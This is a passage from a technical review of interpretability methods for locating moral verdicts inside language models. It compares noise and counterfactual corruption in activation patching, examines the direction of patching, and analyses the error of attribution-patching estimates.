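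In all 14 dictionaries, the new pairs confirmed that these features mainly detect the word "morally" at the position where the researchers measured them. With the word present, phrases about things activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without it, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its former level. In later frames, the features responded to "ethically" at about four fifths of their usual strength and to "socially" at about half. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly any effect.

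The cue-word explanation therefore fits most of the features but not the heads, in the same models and on the same pairs. The two results are compatible because a dictionary is only a description of the model's vectors, and these dictionaries described the relevant part badly, capturing a median of 4% of the difference between the two versions of the original pairs. Failing to find moral features in them is weak evidence that the model has none.

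### Twins: the same harm to someone else or to oneself

The moral pairs also differ from the others in topic. They mention children, medicine and theft more often than tents or hedges, so a component might respond to those subjects and be mistaken for a moral one. The seatbelt pairs control for this. The researchers call them "twins" because they share the same scenario and edit and differ only in who bears the consequence, which is the child in the moral twin and the driver in the prudential one.

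Twins are a hard test of whether neurons favour moral pairs. The neurons that had seemed to do so in four Llama models mostly fail it, because removing them weakens the verdict on both twins. The verdict on the moral twin weakened more only in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, when the word "morally" was left out, and the difference was one or two percentage points.

The models nevertheless represent the difference. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, although nearly all the words were the same. After five example sentences, the models also completed "[phrase] is a matter of" with the human annotators' chosen standard on 81 to 92% of the prompts (chance is 20%).

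Even the ten selected heads write information about a pair's standard into the residual stream. A classifier given their output identified the correct one of the five standards in 83% of cases. The same classifier did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so the information is widespread, and finding it in a head doesn't show what the head is for.

### How much of the verdict is specifically moral

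Whether a model represents a question as moral does affect its verdict a little. In the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers applied a Jacobian lens, which uses the vector at a given layer to estimate which words the model will produce. They removed the direction that the lens associates with moral words, or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight models, this reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and reduced it less or not at all on other pairs. The direction comes from words for morality, not from the pairs, so selection can't explain the effect.

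Some of the remaining difference may come from how well the cue word suits the moral pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, 12 of 14 dictionaries had more features that separated moral pairs from other norms than features that separated one kind of norm from another. Without the word, only 3 did. "Socially" had a similar effect for etiquette, which stood apart from the other norms in 5 dictionaries with that word and in none without it.

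By contrast, moral and other verdicts have a lot in common. The researchers took the average difference between the better and worse versions of pairs about other norms and added it to the residual stream at the final position. This raised moral verdicts too, and the increase across all kinds of pairs was 40 to 240% of the gap. They conclude that the models use shared mechanisms for evaluation, with only a small addition for morality. The evidence for this is good for short phrases and one-word answers in models of this size. It doesn't show what the heads compute, and a longer moral problem might need components that "Mocking a crying child" does not.

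### Other evidence for and against a moral component

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) also found signs of shared evaluation, using a different method. They wrote sentences about 17 good and bad acts, each with four levels of grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate grammar and morality separately. People's two ratings were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's correlated at 0.46. The model gave a grammar rating of −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10, to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no grammatical errors.

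Cho and colleagues report that intervening on the model's morality direction corrected its confusion of morality with grammar. Moral content had affected the grammar ratings, but bad grammar did not lower the moral ratings. A single component for everything good or bad should produce errors in both directions, so these models probably keep some distinction between kinds of value. Several other models, including the closed ones, did not confuse morality with grammar.

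*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a result that seems to favour a moral component. Reblitz-Richardson trained six linear classifiers on OLMo-2 1B, each to distinguish sentences about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences. The six directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six classifiers trained on non-moral concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment. He interprets the overlap as a shared component specific to morality relative to those controls.

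Controls matter here as much as in patching. When the six non-moral concepts all shared one set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral concepts. Even with matched neutral sentences, six kinds of non-moral evaluation would be a better comparison, because tense and topic have little in common, whereas care and loyalty both involve approval and blame. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he did not test whether the shared component is moral or reflects emotional and evaluative language in general.

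Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did include another norm, social convention. They compared violations of it with scenarios about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They calculated a direction for each moral concern from these scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts. The direction separated the relevant posts from the social-norms baseline in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, though the separation was small in the weakest cases (a standardised distance of 0.16, against 0.71 in the strongest). Adding the directions to the residual stream shifted in a regular way the models' answers to a questionnaire about these concerns in 68 of 70 cases.

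This need not contradict the finding that moral verdicts use general heads, because the two studies measure different things. Yu and colleagues show that models distinguish moral concerns from conventions and that this information can change their answers about those concerns. Liga and colleagues asked whether the parts of the model that turn "Comforting" into approval and "Mocking" into condemnation do so only for moral matters. Model size can't explain the difference in results, because both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

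An experiment in the latter study suggests how both can be true. The researchers subtracted the average vector for phrases about other norms from the average vector for moral phrases. The resulting direction is much like those of Yu and colleagues. Adding it made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral. When the prompt asked for a verdict instead, adding the same direction lowered the evaluation of every kind of phrase, including those about manners and harvests.

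## Noise or a counterfactual scenario as the second run

Writing a good opposite version takes a lot of work, because its tokens and tone have to match the original and people have to agree about the verdict. Noise corruption avoids this by using the same scenario twice. A researcher runs "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" as usual, runs it again with random numbers added to the embeddings of "Comforting", and copies activations from the first run into the second. The patch works if the score moves back towards its original value.

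In the run corrupted with noise, the model lacks most of what "Comforting" contributed. A patch can move the score by conveying that the act is kind, by conveying only that the first word is a verb, or by repairing a later computation that the noise disrupted. In a counterfactual run, "Mocking" replaces "Comforting", so the model already has a verb in the right place and works normally. A patch then has an effect only if it carries something that distinguishes comforting from mocking.

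Two related methods need no second run. Zero-ablation replaces an activation with zeros to see what stops working. Mean-ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts, as Liga and colleagues did with their ten heads.

### How much noise

The usual recipe comes from a 2022 study of factual recall by Meng and colleagues. It adds an independent random number to every entry of the embedding, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings (σ):

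noised embedding = embedding + 3σ × z, where each entry of z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1

Noise of three standard deviations obscures the original word without fully removing it. If the embedding's entries have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noised vector is about √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 times as long as the original, and its cosine with the original is about 1/√10, or 0.32. Two unrelated vectors with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a trace of the word remains. With noise of only one standard deviation, the cosine is 0.71.

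This may be why the strength of the noise matters so much. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is slightly weaker than in the usual recipe, the model can still give the correct answer. They add that researchers had largely stopped using the method, partly because the corruption sometimes fails. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that too much noise can disrupt the model's abilities in general.

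Researchers still use Gaussian noise, though. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads models, and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) both use noise at three standard deviations. Kulumba and colleagues use one standard deviation, but they replace the embedding with noise instead of adding noise to it, which removes the original word entirely. To understand an experiment that uses Gaussian noise, readers therefore need to know the scale, whether the researchers added the noise to the embedding or replaced the embedding with it, and how many random draws they averaged.

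Kulumba and colleagues averaged over five noise draws for each prompt. Lu and colleagues used one, which they name as a limitation. They also repeated their analysis at other noise scales and found the same qualitative pattern, but they kept the layer and component fixed. This shows that the layer and component they had chosen still had an effect at those scales, but a search at a different scale might have chosen different ones.

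### Where the two methods disagreed

Zhang and Nanda published the main comparison in 2023, using older models of up to 6 billion parameters. They tested both corruptions on five tasks, always copying activations from the intact run into the corrupted one. For the counterfactual, they replaced the key words with similar ones of the same token length, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

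| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a fact (145 pairs) | GPT-2 XL | Noise gives a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16; with a counterfactual the peak hardly stands out |
| Choosing the right name (500 prompts) | GPT-2 small | The two methods pick out different sets of attention heads |
| Naming a later year (300 prompts) | GPT-2 small | Noise gives a scattered map; a counterfactual gives a readable one |
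| Completing Python documentation (200 prompts) | A four-layer model with only attention | Both find the same two main heads; noise adds several others |
| Addition and subtraction | GPT-J | A counterfactual gives a peak up to four times as sharp |
| Multiplication | GPT-J | The two nearly match |

The first result is the best known because the claim that models recall facts in their middle MLP blocks came from experiments that used noise. Zhang and Nanda found a peak there two to five times as high with noise as with a counterfactual, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together. But the arithmetic results show the opposite pattern, so noise does not always exaggerate the peak. The factual task gave no way to predict which method would give the sharper map for subtraction.

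On the task with years, with the logit difference as the score, noise picked out eight heads and the counterfactual picked out five, with three heads on both lists. The paper describes the two sets as mostly disjoint, which slightly understates this overlap.

The name task shows how noise may affect attention inside the model. In a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Certain late heads attend to the name they will copy. In intact sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved the same way with the names reversed. With noise on the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

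The researchers then restored the outputs of the heads that normally direct this attention. The counterfactual run recovered completely (a normalised logit difference of 1.04), but the noised run recovered only about half (0.49). Noise also gave one early head a negative effect, although earlier work had found that the head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, but they call their evidence tentative. They recommend using a counterfactual where possible, and noise where the tokens can't be aligned or no similar word exists.

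*Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that produce mathematical formulas, follows this recommendation. It replaces activations with averages or with values from counterfactual inputs instead of using noise.

### A more recent test

Kulumba and colleagues provide some evidence from a larger model, Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a certain sequence of three Latin words. The researchers replaced the trigger's nine tokens with noise and patched from the intact run. In their account, attention heads in early layers gather the trigger at the final position, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the last MLP block turns it into a preference for French words.

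Noise also did visible damage here, producing degenerate text in 6 of 10 cases, and it can widen the gap that the researchers divide by to calculate recovery. But their main claims about the structure held when they repeated the analysis with neutral words in place of the trigger. Noise can therefore give a usable map in a modern model.

However, the task suits noise unusually well because the model's default answer is the same as the opposite answer. Without the trigger, the model continues in English, which is the contrast the researchers wanted. In moral scenarios, the default and opposite answers usually differ.

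In the same study, copying the output of single MLP blocks in the middle layers gave recoveries of about −5 to −20%. The researchers attribute these negative values to a mismatch, since each patch put one intact output among activations computed from a damaged prompt. The values could be misread as evidence that the blocks suppress French. In a moral study, the same mismatch could make a component look as if it opposed the verdict.

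### Which words of a moral scenario to damage

In a factual prompt, the choice is fairly obvious: researchers damage the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Moral verdicts often depend on several words together. In "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", the verb names a wrong, "for" says whom the theft helps, and the last words of the phrase say how great the need is. Each can be damaged separately:

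| Damaged words | What the model can still read | What a successful patch may restore |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | … medicine for a dying child | That the act is theft |
| for | Stealing medicine … a dying child | Whether the child gains or loses |
| dying child | Stealing medicine for a … | Who needs the medicine, and how badly |
| The whole phrase | … is morally | Anything at all about the act |

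These are four different experiments. The last is the hardest to interpret, though it looks the most thorough, because nearly every component that helps the model read the sentence can contribute to recovery. Damaging only the verb may raise the verdict score if the model treats the missing verb as something like "buying". A patch that restores "Stealing" then lowers the score again.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of why the words need separate tests. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by combining the two words in one neuron, after an attention head has brought "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Restoring the head's output is enough if only "Nobel" is corrupted, but has no effect if both words are, because "Peace" is still missing. Similarly, restoring a head that carries "for" to the end of a moral scenario might show no effect if "Stealing" is also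 corrupted.

The choice of which words to corrupt can change which heads a search finds, even when the task stays the same. In the name task, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three heads that copy the answer when they corrupted the second mention of "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every combination of method and score found all three. This happened with both noise and counterfactual names. A study of moral verdicts should probably corrupt the verb, the purpose and the victim in turn, and report a separate map for each.

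Noise is awkward for testing a relation such as "for" versus "from". If the noise fully replaces the word, "Stealing medicine for a dying child" and "Stealing medicine from a dying child" become the same prompt, apart from the random draw. The model then has to infer the relation from the remaining words, and it may, for instance, confidently treat the child as the beneficiary because medicine is usually *for* someone. In that case the noised run already produces an approving verdict, so patching from the intact "for" run changes little, even though the verdict depends on that word.

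### Noise leaves a default verdict

A moral scenario corrupted with noise still gets a score, because the model always produces some next word. That score reflects the model's default output when the input contains little information about the act. This default need not be neutral, and it is not the opposite verdict.

The name task roughly illustrates how the two kinds of second run differ. The model gave the originally correct name a probability of 0.48 in the intact sentences, 0.13 with noise on the second mention of "John", and 0.03 with the counterfactual name. The counterfactual made the other name the right answer, whereas noise left the model partly uncertain which name was right.

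Take an invented model that gives an acceptable scenario a score of +2.0 and its unacceptable partner −2.0. When the edited words are noised, both versions get −1.5, because this model tends to condemn acts it can't identify. Now suppose that copying one head's output moves the score by 0.35 towards the intact value in each case:

| | Acceptable version | Unacceptable version |
|---|---|---|
| Intact score | +2.0 | −2.0 |
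| Noised score | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gap to restore | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery from the head | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The head has the same effect on both versions but appears seven times as important for condemnation. When one version is the source run and the other is the receiving run, the gap is 4.0 and a shift of 0.35 would be a recovery of about 0.09, whichever version is the source.

The small gap also makes the second noise map unstable. If the noised score varies by 0.3 between random draws, the gap of 3.5 changes by less than a tenth, but the gap of 0.5 changes by more than half. Dropping scenarios with small gaps would remove most of the unacceptable ones and leave a map of approval. In a model that tends to approve, the same rule would leave a map of condemnation. Two models could then seem to form moral verdicts in different places only because their defaults differ.

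Reporting the raw change in score avoids dividing by a small gap, but the gap is still small. In the invented model, fully restoring the noised unacceptable prompt changes the score by only 0.5. Anyone who uses noise on moral scenarios should therefore report the noised score for each version, averaged over several draws.

### Which run receives the activation

A counterfactual partner removes the problem of the small gap, but the direction of the patch still matters. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from an intact run into a corrupted one "denoising", and the reverse "noising", even when both prompts are ordinary text. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Neither version in a moral pair is corrupt, so "from the acceptable run into the unacceptable run" is clearer than "denoising" or "noising".

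For moral text, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report recoveries in both directions in *Decoded but Unused*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They took 50 events from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each. They asked the model whether the actions were justified.

Gemma-3-4B shifted by an average of 12.18 logits between the sympathetic and condemning tellings, but only after instruction tuning. The difference in the pretrained version was 0.04 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16), so patching would have almost no difference to trace. All ten instruction-tuned models showed the shift, from 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen-2.5-32B. Some of the shift may come from models recognising the characters. Replacing the names with labels such as "Servant H" in 40 of the events reduced Gemma's average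 shift on those events from 8.96 to 6.19.

The opening section gave recoveries at layer 20 of 0.885 for patching from the condemning run into the sympathetic one and 0.521 for the reverse. Those figures cover the 83 events on which the two scores differed by at least 2 logits. On the 65 events where the scores differed by at least 4 logits, the recoveries were 0.787 and 0.234.

If 0.521 and 0.234 are plain averages, the 18 events that the stricter rule removed had an average recovery of about 1.56, so the patch typically overshot the sympathetic score. In the other direction, their average was about 1.24. Events with small differences therefore raised the averages in both directions, and the contrast between the directions is stronger on the events where recovery is more reliable.

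The researchers' explanation is that the model defaults to condemning. They base this on the average scores, which were −12 for the condemning tellings, −8 for the abstract ones and +0.10 for the sympathetic ones. On average, these pairs don't reverse the verdict, since the sympathetic telling only moves the model from strong condemnation to indecision.

However, the abstract tellings may not be a good measure of the default. One describes "a non-consenting agent with diminished cognitive capacity" who dies while others escape. Another mentions a weapon that will kill most of the world's population and adds that a smaller use would have been enough. These descriptions are impersonal, but they still strongly imply that the actions were wrong. The low scores may also partly reflect a preference for the word "No" that is unrelated to morality. Asking whether the actions were *unjustified* would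 separate this preference from moral condemnation, because condemning the actions would then require answering "Yes".

The same contrast could arise in a model with no default leaning. Attention heads after layer 20 can still attend to the story in the receiving run, which the patch leaves unchanged. Suppose the model approves only if both the vector at layer 20 and the output of these later heads favour approval, as with the two kindness signals in the opening section. A condemning vector is then enough to prevent approval, but a sympathetic vector is not enough to produce it.

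The results for separate components don't settle this. The attention heads of layer 20 gave the same small recovery in both directions, while the MLP block gave 0.223 when patched from the condemning run and only 0.026 from the sympathetic one. A general leaning should perhaps have affected the attention patch as well, but both effects may be too small to show it. A better test would use a question or a model that defaults to approval. If the default is the cause, the larger recovery should come from the sympathetic run.

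The direction seems to matter less for location than for size. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues patched their safety verdicts both ways and recorded the layer at which the final position first recovered more than half of the difference:

| Model | Changed word: safe into unsafe | Changed word: unsafe into safe | Changed image: safe into unsafe | Changed image: unsafe into safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
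| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 45 | 45 | 44 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 | 25 | 26 | 25 |

The layers differ by at most two, although the amounts recovered were not symmetric. This agreement may depend partly on the selection of pairs. The researchers kept only pairs that the model classified correctly, so each run contained its own verdict. The fictional events didn't have to meet this condition.

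Liga and colleagues mainly copied activations from the better version into the worse one, and their comparison of moral and other norms held when they reversed the direction. This is reassuring for comparisons between categories, where any bias from the direction may affect both categories equally. A claim that one layer carries a certain fraction of a moral verdict needs figures from both directions, because it involves no comparison in which the bias could cancel out.

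### What noise is good for

The most obvious advantage of noise is that it doesn't require a second scenario. Even in a long story, every token keeps its position, and nobody has to find a single word that reverses the verdict. Noise is therefore an easy way to get a first idea of which sentences matter. A researcher could add noise to one sentence at a time, see which ones change the score most, and then write counterfactual versions of those.

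Noise can also reveal parts of the model that respond equally to both versions of a pair, such as a component that responds only to the crying child. If the researcher damages "child" in the mocking scenario, that component loses its input, and restoring the component's activation may bring back some of the condemnation. Noise also works when the model rates both versions as acceptable. Counterfactual recovery is then meaningless because the behavioural gap is close to zero, but noise may still produce a large difference between the intact and damaged runs.

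It is hard to tell whether a patch restores moral information or just repairs damage. Lu and colleagues ran a useful control for this while tracing factual recall in two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. In the Qwen model, restoring one block's contribution from the intact run raised the score by 0.463 logits, while using the contribution from a different fact changed it by −0.032. The patch had to match the fact, so a general repair can't explain its effect.

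The moral equivalent also needs a patch from an unacceptable act, because two acceptable acts may share the verdict signal that the researcher is looking for. Suppose a patch from "Returning a lost wallet" restores approval in a noised "Comforting" run. The patch could be repairing damage from the noise, or it could be transferring approval from the wallet scenario. A patch from "Keeping a lost wallet" would help to distinguish the two. If this patch also raises the approval score, it is probably repairing damage, but if it lowers the score, it carries something closer to a verdict.

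Other methods corrupt a prompt without using noise or depending on a single partner. *Explaining the Explainer* averages a component's activations over many alternative tokens. For the playground scenario, one could average over "Ignoring", "Photographing", "Feeding" and other fitting verbs. The averaged activations should be less unusual than those produced by noise, but an average over kind, cruel and indifferent acts would again be a default. Scores from this method should be reported in the same way.

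No study appears to have compared noise and counterfactual corruption on the same moral pairs. Liga et al. and *Decoded but Unused* both patch between readable texts, so the evidence that the type of corruption changes the patching map comes from tasks about facts, names, years and sums. A comparison would not be hard to run, since Liga et al.'s 80 validated moral pairs already have matching token positions. Each pair would need four maps, one for each patching direction between the two versions and one for each version against its own noised run. The noise maps would require actual activation patching, because gradient estimates can be poor for changes this large.

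## Attribution patching and the size of its error

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying its size by the gradient of the verdict score just before the patch. One calculation covers every component, so the method is fast enough to screen a whole model. However, the estimates are poor for large changes because they treat the gradient as constant, and the estimate for a given component can be several times too small or too large.

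### The estimate and its leading error

Let *a* be an activation in the receiving run and *d* the source run's activation minus *a*. Let *M* be the verdict score as a function of this one activation, with the rest of the receiving run fixed. Activation patching measures

true effect = M(a + d) − M(a)

The gradient *g* of *M* at *a* is a list of rates, one for each entry of *a*, at which the score changes as that entry changes. Attribution patching multiplies each rate by the corresponding entry of *d* and adds up the results:

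estimate = g · d

A backward pass, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates *g* for every activation at once. The screen therefore takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Activation patching takes another run for every component, or 340 runs for a map of ten tokens and 34 layers. Patching single neurons takes far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

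Taylor's theorem gives the error of the estimate:

M(a + d) − M(a) = g · d + ½ d′Hd + remainder

The leading error is ½ d′Hd, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score, and d′Hd measures how strongly the score curves in the direction of the patch. If the curvature changes smoothly, the remainder is at most a constant times the cube of the length of *d*, so it matters little for short patches but can dominate for long ones.

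Doubling *d* doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error. Relative to the estimate, the error doubles.

### A saturated score

Suppose the score is a probability computed from a single number x by the logistic function, M(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Let x start at a = −4 and let the patch add d = 8, which raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.982.

- True effect: 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964
- First-order estimate: 0.0177 × 8 = 0.141
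- Second-order estimate: 0.141 + ½ × 0.0170 × 8² = 0.686

The curve is almost flat at −4, so the gradient misses about 85% of the effect. The second-order term recovers much of it, but adding the third-order term brings the estimate to 2.03, and a change in probability cannot exceed 1. Further terms would not help, because the Taylor series around −4 converges only for changes smaller than about 5.1.

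If the score is instead the logit itself, M(x) = x, the true effect and the estimate are both 8, and the error is zero. The error therefore depends on the choice of score, even when the model and the patch stay the same.

In a real network, using a logit removes only the last source of curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, an older open model. The estimates were off by 41% with a probability or a log-probability, 39% with a logit difference and 33% with a single logit. Probability and log-probability gave the same error because one neuron changes the answer too little for the curvature of the logarithm to matter. Copying a whole vector at the final position of a moral pair changes the answer much more, so the choice of score could matter more.

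### Weak fits and missed components

The first careful tests, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now small and old. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimated the effects of edges, the connections between pairs of components. On a Python documentation completion task, their estimates fit the results of exact patching weakly, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

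The slope is weak evidence that the estimates are generally double the true effects. It almost equals the square root of R² (0.52), which for an ordinary least-squares line means that the estimates and the true effects have about the same spread. Scatter alone would therefore produce a slope of about one half. Some individual edges were overestimated, though. When the researchers moved one edge's activation gradually towards its new value, the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial rate overstated the effect.

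Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, and overall did so better than a slower search based on exact patches. Screening only requires the important edges to rank near the top, so this result doesn't justify reporting the estimates as effect sizes.

Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails completely when researchers score a patch by KL divergence, a measure of how far the patched model's word probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before the patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero, whatever the true effects. A verdict score built from approving and condemning words doesn't have this problem.

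One exact run can correct an estimate that is too high, but a researcher who checks only the components with the highest estimates will miss any whose estimate is far too low. Kramár and colleagues looked for these false negatives, which have a large effect but a small estimate, in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and found two causes.

One source of error is saturated attention. An attention head sets its weights on earlier tokens with a softmax function, which makes them positive and sum to 1. When only one token's input to the softmax changes, the weight on that token follows the logistic function of the example above. If a patch raises a head's weight on "Mocking" from 0.018 to 0.982, the gradient gives an estimated rise of 0.141 instead of 0.964. The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all heads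 together, this takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

The other cause is cancellation between paths. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.999, an error of 11%, the total estimate is 0.001, a hundredth of the true effect. To reduce this error, the researchers set the gradient through one layer to zero, repeat this for each layer in turn, and average the absolute estimates. In a 24-layer model where the indirect path runs through a single layer, the average would be about 0.044. That is still too low, but it may be high enough for someone to check the component. This method needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

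With both repairs, the method found the most important components for single prompt pairs in fewer runs than the alternatives. It worked only somewhat less well when the pair was two unrelated stretches of text. The second repair helped less over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues evaluated the ranking of the components, not the size of the estimates. They advise ordinary patching for whole layers, where they are less sure that the approximation works.

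### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang later measured the second-order term directly, in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They claim that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. To test this on MLP neurons, they compared the curvature (second derivative) of the neuron's activation function with that of the final score. In three model families, the final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

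This comparison is somewhat biased against the local explanation. By the chain rule, a neuron's own curvature is multiplied by the score's gradient with respect to the neuron's output, which can differ greatly between neurons. The local measure leaves this factor out, so it could correlate poorly with the network's curvature even if the neuron were the only source of that curvature.

The paper's median errors for different kinds of component also point the other way for neurons:

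| Component | Model | Error of the gradient estimate | Error with the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
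| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it just after, but attribution patching's error is eight times as large before the function. Only the activation function separates the two points, so it probably causes most of the error for neurons. Researchers screening neurons can avoid most of this error by taking the gradient after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

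The claim about the rest of the network fits the residual stream better, because a vector there has no activation function of its own. Errors of 42 to 45% matter for moral research because the usual layer-by-token map is made by patching these vectors. Layer normalisation, which divides each vector by a measure of its size, may be part of the cause. The patched and original vectors often have similar lengths but different directions, while the gradient also allows for a change in length. Kramár and colleagues expect that treating the divisor as a constant would improve estimates for the residual stream, but they leave testing this to future work.

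### A score for doubtful estimates

The size of the leading error relative to the estimate can serve as a warning:

reliability score = |½ d′Hd| / |g · d|

A value near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the logistic example the score is 0.545 / 0.141, or 3.9, so the error may be much larger than the estimate.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of those that passed. The score is therefore more reliable when it passes a component than when it flags one. It worked much better once they left out the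 quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects, where a large relative error seldom matters.

One head in GPT-2 small shows why it is useful to flag unreliable estimates. On the task of choosing the right name, it had the seventh-largest true effect (0.765), but its estimated effect was only 0.174, which ranked 27th. The second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it for an exact check.

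### What a correction gains and what it costs

Adding ½ d′Hd to the estimate requires only the product *Hd*, which a second backward pass can compute without forming the whole Hessian. For long patches, Zhang and Wang split *d* into equal steps and apply the correction at each one. On the logistic example, five steps give an estimate of 0.979, close to the true value of 0.964.

They measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects:

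| Task and model | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Choosing a name, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Choosing a name, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Naming a later year, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Completing a fact, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well on some tasks but hardly changes the result on factual completion. It more than doubles the error in the third row, where the patches were too long for a single step.

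The remaining errors are puzzling. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from *a* to *a + d* and multiplies it by *d*. With gradients at the midpoints of four equal steps, it gives 0.967 on the logistic example, and with enough steps it must give the exact effect. But on the third row's task, its error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Curvature along the path can't explain an error that doesn't shrink with more steps. Perhaps the gradient code and the patching code measured slightly different quantities, or rounding affected one of them. Until someone finds the cause, the improvements in the table are more informative than the absolute errors.

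A more serious objection to these corrections is that they take more compute than exact patching. Integrated gradients with ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes and leaves no approximation error. A second-order correction for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch takes one forward pass.

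Corrections save time only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by multiplying the Hessian by the patches of all components together. The result also includes interactions between components, which no single patch contains. For example, a model's approval score might be the product of two heads' kindness signals, both 0 in the receiving run and 1 in the source run. Patching either head alone doesn't change the score, but the combined calculation gives each head an effect of one half. Integrated gradients has a similar shortcut that moves all components along the path at once, and its result also includes interactions.

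### Correcting the estimates with exact patches

The same two researchers and a third colleague have since used exact patches to correct attribution patching (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* begins with a small demonstration on GPT-2, in which four components accounted for 80% of the error on the test prompts. Components with large errors on one set of prompts mostly had large errors in the same direction on the other set, so a researcher who finds these components on a few prompts can anticipate the errors on others.

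Their method for a single prompt uses 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron from the gradient.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw 64 neurons at random, eight from each group.
3. Patch these neurons exactly, and add their median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

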